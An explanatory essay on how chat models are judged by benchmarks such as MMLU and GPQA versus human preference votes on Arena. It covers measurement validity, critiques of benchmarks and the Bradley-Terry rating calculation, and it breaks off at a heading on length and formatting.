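# What evaluation benchmarks are for when chat models are judged by human preference

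## Test scores and human votes: two ways to judge a chat model

A chat model is a language model, a program that produces text, trained to answer people in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People who build, buy or study chat models judge them mainly by two methods, benchmarks and human preference evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on every model. Human preference evaluation ranks models by the answers people say they prefer. It usually relies on pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt (the text a user types in) and picks the better one or declares a tie.

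Researchers used to rank language models mainly by benchmark scores. After chat models arrived, researchers began to base much of the ranking on human votes instead, especially those cast by visitors to a public website called Arena. (It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026.) Developers still run benchmarks, but it is not entirely clear what a fixed test can establish now that they can ask people directly which answers they like.

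### One test question and its score

MMLU is a typical benchmark, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The test itself uses about 14,000 of the questions.

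*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives a sample chemistry question about bromine at standard temperature and pressure. The model has to choose between (A) a colorless gas, (B) a red-brown liquid that evaporates easily, (C) a colorless liquid that evaporates easily and (D) a yellow metallic solid. The right answer is B.

To score a model, the evaluator shows it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, the new question, and then "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the evaluator takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's choice. The model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right, and blind guessing yields 25%.

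In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the benchmark. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues report that people without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5%. They estimate, partly by guesswork, that experts would score about 89.8%. GPT-3's score also varied by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

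People mostly want language models to write, but Hendrycks and colleagues made MMLU a multiple-choice test so that it would be simple to score. Free text, they said, is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. A model can correctly answer a question about bromine without being able to explain the element to a fourteen-year-old, and its score won't show whether it can. Researchers have kept using the test anyway. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) draws on the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions and still describes MMLU as a standard benchmark.

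### One conversation and its vote

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a short retirement toast for a colleague. Two models answer side by side, and the site hides their names. One toast is brief and warm. The other is longer and has three jokes. There is no answer key, and two sensible people could well disagree about which toast is better.

In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that announced the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explain that the visitor can then keep chatting with both models or vote for the one they think is better. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and the ranking uses only votes cast while the names were hidden, so that famous brands get no advantage. The visitor can then start again with two new, randomly chosen models.

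A single vote records that one person preferred one answer to another. With thousands of votes, the site can calculate a rating for each model, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model's answer will beat the other's. The first leaderboard used 4,700 votes from one week and covered nine models. Vicuna, a model from the same circle of researchers, led with 1169 points, ahead of Koala with 1082. On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, that gap means Vicuna should beat Koala roughly 62 times out of 100.

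GPT-3's 43.9% is the share of questions it answered correctly, on a scale where random guessing would score about 25% and a perfect score is 100%. Vicuna's rating of 1169 only measures how it performed relative to the other eight models. All nine could have been bad at writing toasts and still received the same ratings.

### Why researchers turned to human judges

Before chat models, programs that graded free text usually compared it with a reference written by a person. The best-known metric of this kind, BLEU, came from machine translation. It gives a text a score between 0 and 1 based on how many short word sequences it shares with the reference. Such metrics were appealing because, as the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) points out, once someone has written the script, nobody has to spend time and money recruiting human evaluators.

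Scoring text by the words it shares with a reference works tolerably when the task determines the wording, as translation partly does, but conversation leaves the wording open. If a friend asks "Are you coming tonight?" and the reference reply is "Yes, see you at eight", then "Sorry, I have to work" is a good reply that shares no words with it. *Generate, Evaluate, and Select* (2022) gives this as a reason BLEU fails in dialogue, since a remark has many appropriate replies and BLEU scores a reply by its resemblance to only one of them.

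*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) tested whether automatic metrics agreed with human ratings of replies in conversations from Twitter and a technical-support forum for Ubuntu. People rated replies from several systems, mixed with human-written and randomly drawn ones. The version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to four words showed very weak correlation with the human ratings, if any. It gave nearly every reply a score of practically zero, and only four scores exceeded one billionth. No metric correlated significantly with the human ratings on the Ubuntu conversations, though a few showed small positive correlations on Twitter. Later authors have sometimes described this as "no correlation at all", which slightly overstates the result, but a metric that weak is still no use for ranking dialogue systems.

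The BLEU result discredits one way of grading free text, but it doesn't apply to exams with an answer key, where a program only has to check whether the model chose the right option. The best early evidence against relying on such exams is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 further on example answers written by people and on rankings in which about 40 contractors ordered answers by quality. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors then judged answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in the training. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in the sense that they chose the smaller model's answers over those of a shared baseline more often. When they directly compared 175-billion-parameter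 versions of both, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

A 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 25.9% on MMLU, about what random guessing would get. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had the same design and was about half the size, and further training on how to answer was unlikely to teach it much chemistry or law. It would probably have scored far below the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, yet people preferred its answers.

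Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model might have merely learned the tastes of these contractors, whom OpenAI had screened and instructed and who had also supplied the training data. They hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The prompts might also have favored InstructGPT, since customers had written most of them for early versions of it, but prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 gave much the same result. The remaining objection is that the contractors were not the customers and had to guess what somebody else had wanted.

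The paper also offers an explanation for the gap between exam performance and preference. Public test sets favor tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classification and question answering. By the contractors' count, those made up about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues tested this explanation by training GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of traditional public tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The training that improved InstructGPT's ratings also lowered its scores on several benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training material back in.

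In the same paper, OpenAI still used benchmarks with fixed question sets to check for toxic text and falsehoods. On one of them, TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

### Arena's growth into a business

A few dozen paid contractors judged InstructGPT's answers, while Arena, which opened on 24 April 2023, let anyone with a web browser judge. According to a profile by Felicis, one of Arena's investors, the site grew out of a smaller exercise at the University of California, Berkeley, where the doctoral student Wei-Lin Chiang had asked fellow students to help compare a language model's verdicts on answers with human preferences. The site drew 30,000 votes in its first month. Zheng and colleagues justified it by arguing, as critics of BLEU had, that users ask open-ended questions and that it is very hard to write a program to grade the replies.

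Arena itself published test scores alongside ratings from human votes. In June 2023, the leaderboard in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (2023) had three scores: a rating from 42,000 votes, the MMLU score, and a score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that OpenAI's GPT-4 graded. GPT-4 was acting as an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) calls such judges standard practice for open-ended tasks and cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

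When the academic paper on the site, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), came out, the site's ranking was among the most widely cited in the field. The paper also reports that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, though the site's own team made the comparison. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported that the founders set up a company in April 2025. That month, LMArena (2025) said it had evaluated more than 400 models and run more than 300 pre-release evaluations. Developers had come to use the site for testing. OpenAI, for example, entered GPT-5 under the codename "summit" before launching it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

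On 16 September 2025 LMArena began selling a service called AI Evaluations. Customers get detailed analyses of how their models fare with Arena's users, samples of the underlying feedback so they can audit the results, and guaranteed delivery times. In its announcement LMArena reported more than 250 million conversations to date, over 3 million monthly users and over 2 million votes a month. At that rate most conversations must end without a vote, so the ranking reflects the preferences of the users who choose to vote.

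The service's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), although customers pay for what they use and have not committed to recurring payments. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised it. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors put in another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

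Arena's customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks, which creates a potential conflict of interest. The company promises to evaluate every model by the same method, whether or not its developer is a paying customer, and to keep the public leaderboard free. At the time of the October funding, Arena said it now measures factual accuracy and performance on longer tasks, such as coding and document analysis, as well as human preference.

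### The usual case for each method

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) asked what role benchmarks should keep now that people judge chat models directly. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, they summarize the common view that human ratings are the gold standard but expensive, slow and noisy, while benchmarks are cheap, fast and precise. People repeat this view so often that it can pass for established fact, but it combines several claims, some better supported than others.

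The strongest advantages of test scores are speed and repeatability. A program can mark 14,000 MMLU answers without human help, and anyone can put the same questions to next year's model. Nobody can repeat a week of voting on Arena, because the visitors and their questions will have changed. But a fixed set of public questions can end up in the text developers use to train their models, and then a high score may reflect memory. A long exam can also produce a very precise score, but that score may not show how well the model writes a toast.

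The cost of human ratings depends on who gives them. OpenAI had to hire and train contractors, whereas Arena's visitors vote without pay, and the site's main expense is presumably running the models. Ratings are also noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had chosen at random. Collecting many votes averages out this disagreement, but it doesn't correct for a taste or a mistake that most voters share.

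The main argument for human ratings is that they come closer to what users want. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, argues that the only way to measure how useful AI is in practice is to let real users try it. That seems right for the retirement toast, since the person giving the speech is the best available judge of it. But MMLU contains a question about a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, in which the model must identify the damaged blood vessel responsible. People without special training got about a third of MMLU's questions right. If they were shown two confident, conflicting answers to the thyroid question, most of them would have little to go on except how the answers sounded.

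## Deciding what the evaluation has to show

Suppose Arena's visitors compare two models' answers to the question about low calcium after thyroid surgery, and model A wins 70 of 100 votes. An evaluator can fairly conclude that these visitors preferred A's answers, but not that A knows more anatomy, because few of the voters could tell which answer was right.

People who design exams and psychological tests call this a matter of validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. Most of them hold that no test is valid in itself. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

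In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI. Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field get about 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34%, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question. A high score on GPQA is decent evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice science questions. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer open-ended ones, and weaker still that it can reason in general, although developers have cited GPQA as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning".

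Some of the same researchers summarized the method for policymakers in *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), as three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? For example, accuracy at arithmetic supports the claim that people can use a model as a calculator, but not the claim that the model is intelligent.

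The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that validity belongs to the test, not to the conclusions drawn from its scores. In their view, a test is valid if differences in the quality being measured cause the differences in scores, and how people use the scores is a separate matter. This definition is simpler, and it fits the fact that a thermometer still works when someone misreads it. But one chat-model score can end up in a product announcement, a purchasing decision and a regulator's file, with a different conclusion each time, so in practice it makes more sense to check each conclusion separately.

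### The kinds of validity

A test has content validity if its tasks cover the construct, meaning the quality the test is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because AIME bans calculators, its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle awkward ones.

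Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for such gaps automatically. They ran the questions from ten common benchmarks through a language model and recorded which of its tens of thousands of internal concepts became active. English football, particularly Manchester's teams, was among the most heavily covered subjects. The questions never activated 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, and some of these related to law. A gap matters only if the claim being made about the model covers that subject. A mathematics test doesn't need to include legal concepts, but a test used to sell a model as an all-round office assistant probably does.

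A test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome that matters. Scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, help predict students' later grades, so an admissions office can use them for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what the SAT measures. Salaudeen and colleagues found no comparable evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, whose creators had not checked whether scores predict success in real exams or coursework.

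Construct validity is harder to establish, because scores have to fit a theory of the quality being measured. If GPQA measures scientific reasoning, then models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests, and their scores should not simply reflect how many facts they remember. Salaudeen and colleagues consider both points unproven. A test can also have one kind of validity without the other. SAT scores, for example, could predict grades well and still measure intelligence poorly, since grades also depend on how teachers mark.

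A result may also fail to hold in other settings, which is a problem of external validity. A model that does well on four-option medical exam questions may do worse when a worried patient describes the symptoms out of order.

Some theorists count the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators used to decide which models pose a systemic risk, and the developers of those models have extra duties. If the benchmarks don't capture the risk, regulators may feel safe when they shouldn't. Borsboom would call that a bad policy rather than an invalid test, but whoever chooses the test has to consider the consequences either way.

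### From a claim to an instrument

A company might want to claim that its chat model gives better career advice, or that it knows more medicine. These claims need different evidence, even though they look alike.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) describe four levels of measurement: the loose everyday concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the measurements themselves. They complain that AI researchers tend to skip the definition and go straight from the everyday concept to the instrument. For career advice, most of the difficulty is in the definition.

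"Better" career advice could mean advice that the people asking for it prefer, advice with fewer factual errors about things like notice periods or the entry requirements for nursing, or advice that leaves people in better jobs a few years later. These can conflict, since a frank answer about someone's chances of becoming an airline pilot may be accurate but unpopular.

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for stating what an evaluation measures: the amount of a concept in a population of instances. If the company means preference, the amount is the share of comparisons its model wins, the concept is the preference of the person asking, and the population is the career questions its customers are likely to ask. The company then needs votes, ideally from those customers.

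Arena's data come close to this. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 of the site's 2025 judgments by topic, and one category is "HR & Career". A model that wins most of its comparisons in that category gives career answers that Arena's voters like. Whether the company's customers would like those answers too depends on how closely the customers resemble the voters.

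If the company means factual accuracy, it needs a benchmark of career questions with a regularly updated answer key. If it means better jobs, neither a benchmark nor preference ratings would be enough. The company would have to assign jobseekers at random to one model or another and later compare how they fared. That would take a year or more, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. A careful company would therefore settle for a smaller claim, for example that users prefer its model's career advice and that the advice contains few factual errors.

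The claim about medicine is easier to define. To "know more medicine" can mean correctly answering a larger share of the questions on which doctors agree. A benchmark measures this directly if its questions cover the field and the model has not seen them in training. Jung and colleagues also have a category called "Medical & Clinical Analysis", but a high win rate there would mostly show that a model's medical answers appeal to people who can't check them. A panel of doctors could compare the answers, but the evidence would come from their medical knowledge, and their taste in prose could distort the result.

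An exam score does not establish that a model can diagnose patients. Salaudeen and colleagues set out the steps needed to infer diagnostic ability from a GPQA score. The score has to reflect scientific reasoning, scientific reasoning has to overlap with medical reasoning, and medical reasoning has to produce correct diagnoses. Each step needs its own evidence. A test built from medical questions requires fewer steps, but it still doesn't show how the model handles a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. Votes don't supply the missing evidence either, since a patient can be satisfied with a wrong diagnosis.

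### What critics found wrong with benchmarks

Complaints about benchmarks are older than ChatGPT. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to treating benchmarks as measures of general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. He finds rooms such as "The Carrot Room", and finally a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

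They apply the comparison to GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks, and to ImageNet, a collection of images. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They discarded many for practical reasons, such as licensing trouble or model scores that were already too high. No theory of language understanding guided the choice. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called its model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general AI". In ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China.

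Raji and colleagues don't think adding more tasks would make a benchmark complete. They want benchmarks to test concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as audits, systematic sets of test cases and close study of a model's errors.

The argument is convincing against the Microsoft statement, but it doesn't rule out all general conclusions from benchmarks. Every test is a sample, and a sample can support a general conclusion if someone has defined what it is a sample of. A haphazard set of tasks can also predict something useful. Salaudeen and colleagues note that models with better ImageNet scores also tended to do better at other image tasks, including identifying wild animals in photographs. So ImageNet has some criterion validity despite its odd contents, though this is far from enough to establish "visual understanding".

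Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, are more interested in repairing benchmarks. By the time they wrote, models had matched or beaten human scores on most popular language tests while still failing simple checks of the same skills. They propose four criteria for a sound benchmark:

- A better score should be strong evidence that the model is better at the task.
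- The answer key should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter.
- It should expose harmful social biases and give developers no reason to build biased models.

Ambiguous questions make an answer key less reliable. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued for yes. On questions like this, a model can score higher than any individual person by learning which answer people usually give, without understanding the subject any better. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the examples in several collections of questions about whether one sentence implies another were significantly ambiguous.

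One popular remedy was to keep only the questions that some existing model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl think this is a bad idea because, although it guarantees a hard test, it can remove whole skills that the existing model has mastered. A new model could then top the ranking by making different mistakes instead of fewer, because the questions that would reveal its mistakes have been removed. Bowman and Dahl would rather have experts fill the gaps in questions written by non-experts, have several people check each answer, and add separate tests for bias. They admit that no simple procedure can establish that a benchmark is valid.

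Both papers argue from a few cases. Bean and colleagues wanted to know how common the problems are. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed these to 2,189 by searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to discard the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each of these, an expert recorded what the authors wanted to measure, what tasks and scoring they used, and what they claimed.

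About 78% of the papers defined the quality they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with an answer key, while 13% used human ratings. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 53% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, a generous count that includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want.

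These figures describe what authors reported, and discussing validity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a benchmark to be sound. The coding also took judgment. When second reviewers repeated it for 46 papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the coding is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one in statistical testing. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

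Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the quality they want to measure, test as little else as possible, choose representative questions, and admit the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for leaked questions, report uncertainty, study models' errors, and explain why the score supports the claim. Bean and colleagues demonstrate these recommendations on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that its creators describe as useful for probing reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has separated the three skills. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but that claims about general logical reasoning need more support.

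Salaudeen and colleagues would also handle an imperfect benchmark this way, by keeping the test and narrowing the claim. For someone choosing among existing benchmarks, this is the easiest fix and often the only one available. It relies on people resisting the larger claim, which is better for marketing. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) assigns some of the responsibility to reviewers of research papers, who should ask authors to justify each benchmark and should not accept its popularity as a reason. The problem has spread to newer kinds of test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that evaluations of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, do not support the productivity claims people base on them.

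### What a vote measures

The many questions critics have raised about benchmarks should also be asked about human votes. An Arena rating directly measures how often website visitors who choose to vote prefer a model's answers to those of other models, on whatever prompts they happen to enter. Few people care about that for its own sake. Most treat the rating as a sign of something broader, such as helpfulness or overall quality, and that interpretation needs the same kind of evidence as a claim based on GLUE scores.

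The prompts are lopsided in content. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons, although the replies were often similar in quality. Another 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", which had become a popular test for models.

The mix matters because rankings change with the topic. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. A company that wants a model for spreadsheets could easily pick the wrong one from the overall list. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users choose and weight the topics they care about, which is a sensible fix for this particular problem.

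Reweighting does not help if voters reward the wrong thing. Jung and colleagues also had two language models mark replies to mathematics questions with definite answers, and kept the 2,143 questions on which the models agreed. In 23% of these, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one in 74% of those cases. When both replies were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation.

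Preference votes go to the right answer about three times in four, so they clearly depend on more than persuasion. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) are therefore too harsh in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay hostile to most claims about AI progress, when they conclude that preference rankings measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries". But the errors Jung and colleagues saw tended to involve complicated formulas or exact calculations, such as taxes and discount rates, and people who ask about their taxes usually want the right figure.

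Defenders of votes can reasonably reply that a company selling a chat model to the public wants people to like its answers, so preference is the target itself, not a proxy. If that is right, much of the worry about validity disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues' framework supports this up to a point, because there is no gap between score and construct when someone measures the very thing the claim is about. It would still be unclear whether the prompts cover what customers will ask and whether the result holds in the setting where they will use the product.

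An Arena visitor sees two answers side by side, votes within minutes, and has no stake in either model, whereas a customer sees one answer, may act on it, and decides months later whether to renew a subscription. Votes might still predict renewals well. That is a question of criterion validity, which a company can check against its own sales records.

A deeper difficulty with the defence is that customers care about more than the text in front of them. Someone who votes for a clear but wrong tax calculation, believing it correct, would presumably change the vote on learning of the mistake, because they wanted a correct answer. The defence therefore works best where reading the answer is enough to judge it, as with the retirement toast, the tone of a condolence letter and a good deal of career advice. It fails for the thyroid question, even if the company cares only about pleasing its customers.

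### Rankings that researchers distrust and use anyway

How much evidence a ranking needs also depends on how people use it. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, about leaderboards, the public rankings of models. They report that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as what they call "weak priors", rough hints for narrowing the choice. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and seven relied heavily on trying models themselves.

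All eight preferred vote-based rankings to those based on fixed tests. One said Arena was more reliable because its prompts came from actual users. Another did not know how to interpret the difference between MMLU scores of 68% and 72%. Seven mentioned that developers can tune a model to a fixed test, but five also knew that people can manipulate votes.

The paradox is probably less sharp than the title suggests. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, so they could hardly have been relying on them despite their doubts. The paper's text also counts all eight as skeptical, while a chart shows six. The participants were few and were recruited through one university department and personal contacts, so the study can show that an attitude exists but not how common it is. Their shared liking for Arena is evidence that they trust its ranking,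 but people can trust a ranking that isn't valid.

Still, people can reasonably use a ranking they distrust, since even a crude ranking can show that a model is worth an afternoon's testing. The three researchers who worked on language processing described a more demanding use. Reviewers expect their papers to include comparisons with the top-ranked models. One of the eight participants worked in a field where reviewers sometimes ask why a paper did not use a larger model, and thought this unfair to researchers without Google's resources.

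## Collecting human ratings and turning them into a ranking

A company needs votes to support a claim that users prefer its model's career advice. Before collecting them, it has to decide who asks the questions, who judges the answers and what the judges can record. Then it has to turn thousands of votes into a ranking. Choices at either stage can change which model comes first.

### Whose questions and whose judgment

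*Chatbot Arena* explains that Arena lets visitors write their own prompts because its team wanted varied questions that resembled real use. Voters therefore know what their questions were for. But different models end up answering different questions, and some questions come up repeatedly. The site keeps only some of the votes on its most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

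A company could instead ask every model the same questions, as a benchmark does. That makes the comparison more even, but raters then judge answers to questions somebody else asked. OpenAI's contractors had this problem when they rated InstructGPT's answers.

The raters can be volunteers, paid members of the public or experts. Volunteers are cheap, but they select themselves, and Arena's team expected most of theirs to be hobbyists and researchers. To see how much expertise matters, the team gave graduate students at Berkeley 160 battles (Arena's word for comparisons) between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Arena's voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time. Two students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other.

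Like the two students, the voters also preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, but they did so in 81% of battles, compared with 89% and 87% for the students. The team attributes the difference mostly to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. It is reassuring that the crowd got the order right, but the contests were so lopsided that the result is little evidence of whether volunteers and experts would agree on two models of nearly equal quality.

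Arena's conversations averaged 1.3 turns in early 2024, so most voters saw only one answer from each model before voting. That is enough to judge a retirement toast but probably not career advice, because a good adviser first asks about the person's training and savings. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) required at least three turns, and the median was six. Like Arena, they sent each message to both models, because separate conversations would soon have become too different to compare. But a follow-up written in reply to one model's answer may make little sense as a reply to the other's.

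Arena hides the models' names, but some visitors ask a model who made it, and the answer can reveal which model it is. Arena uses a language model to find these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes, and discards them.

Anonymous battles differ from how people normally use a chatbot. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and in May it started counting the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these conversations bring longer and harder prompts, but also two new biases. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings. The data company Scale AI also places comparisons inside ordinary chats, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a correction for how long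 each answer takes to load.

### Scores, choices and ties

Raters can score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 7, or see two answers and choose one. OpenAI's contractors did both for InstructGPT. Unlike a choice, a score shows whether an answer is any good. But people use scales differently. A strict rater's 4 may mean the same as a generous rater's 6, even though the two can still agree on which of two answers is better. Arena's designers chose comparisons because they saw no way to hold a large, changing crowd to one grading standard.

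Because some comparisons have no winner, Arena lets voters choose "tie" or "both are bad" as well as the left or right answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.8 million of the site's battles from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters picked no winner in more than a third of them, calling 18.7% ties and rejecting both answers in another 17.0%.

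The simplest way to handle ties and "both are bad" votes is to drop them. Another is to give each model half a win, as Chen and colleagues did. When they dropped these votes instead, the resulting ratings correlated at 0.999 with the originals, so the choice hardly affects a ranking built on this much data. It matters more to a company that wants to know whether its answers are good enough to sell, because each model gets half a win whether both answers are excellent or both are useless.

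### From votes to ratings

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, and B beats C in 60% of theirs. A win rate against one opponent isn't a fair basis for ranking, since some models face harder opponents than others. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each model a single rating, R, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

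P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The 400 comes from chess and only sets the size of a point. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A should then win 1/(1 + 0.56) of the votes, or about 64%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Rating gap | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
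| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The preference margin, written δ, is how far a model's share of decisive votes lies from 50%. It is 14 percentage points for a 100-point rating gap and 3 for a 20-point gap, so a model 20 points behind on a leaderboard still wins 47 out of 100 decisive votes. Between closely matched models, seven rating points are worth about one percentage point.

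To find the ratings, a program looks for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose three models have met in 100 battles per pair, with no ties:

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Share the fitted ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 62% |
| B against C | 60 | 62% |
| A against C | 75 | 73% |

The best-fitting ratings put A 86 points above B, and B 86 points above C. No set of ratings reproduces all three results exactly, because two 60–40 results imply that A should beat C 69% of the time, and A won 75%. The fit does match each model's total number of wins. A won 135 of its 200 battles, and the ratings predict 62 wins against B and 73 against C, which also total 135.

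The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 500 to each of the scores 1086, 1000 and 914 would leave every prediction the same. The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly. Without any battles between A and C, the two 60–40 results would put A about 141 points ahead of C. This is useful for a site with hundreds of models, where most pairs will rarely be compared.

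One number per model can't represent every pattern of votes. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, the fitted ratings are all equal, and the ranking shows a three-way tie although no pair tied. Such a cycle could arise if A writes the best jokes, B the best code and C the best letters, and the prompts differ from pair to pair. *Chatbot Arena* accepts that the formula may not be exactly right, and calculates the uncertainty of the ratings by a method that doesn't assume it is.

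Arena first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which update after every battle. A win over a stronger opponent earns more points than a win over a weaker one. Elo suits chess players because their strength changes, but a fixed model's strength stays the same, and under Elo its rating depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. The team switched to fitting all the votes at once because that gives better estimates.

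A popular model can have thousands of battles against some opponents and hardly any against others, so Arena gives less weight to each battle between pairs that are matched often. Arena also publishes the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have, given the uncertainty in the ratings.

Petrova and colleagues keep ties in the calculation. In their version, the chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the proportion e^η : ν : e^(−η), where η is A's advantage and ν measures how readily people declare ties. For two equal models, the proportion is 1 : ν : 1, so a ν of 0.22 means 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 means 65%. They estimate ν from the votes, so the evaluator does not have to decide in advance how much a tie should count.

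### Adjusting for length and formatting

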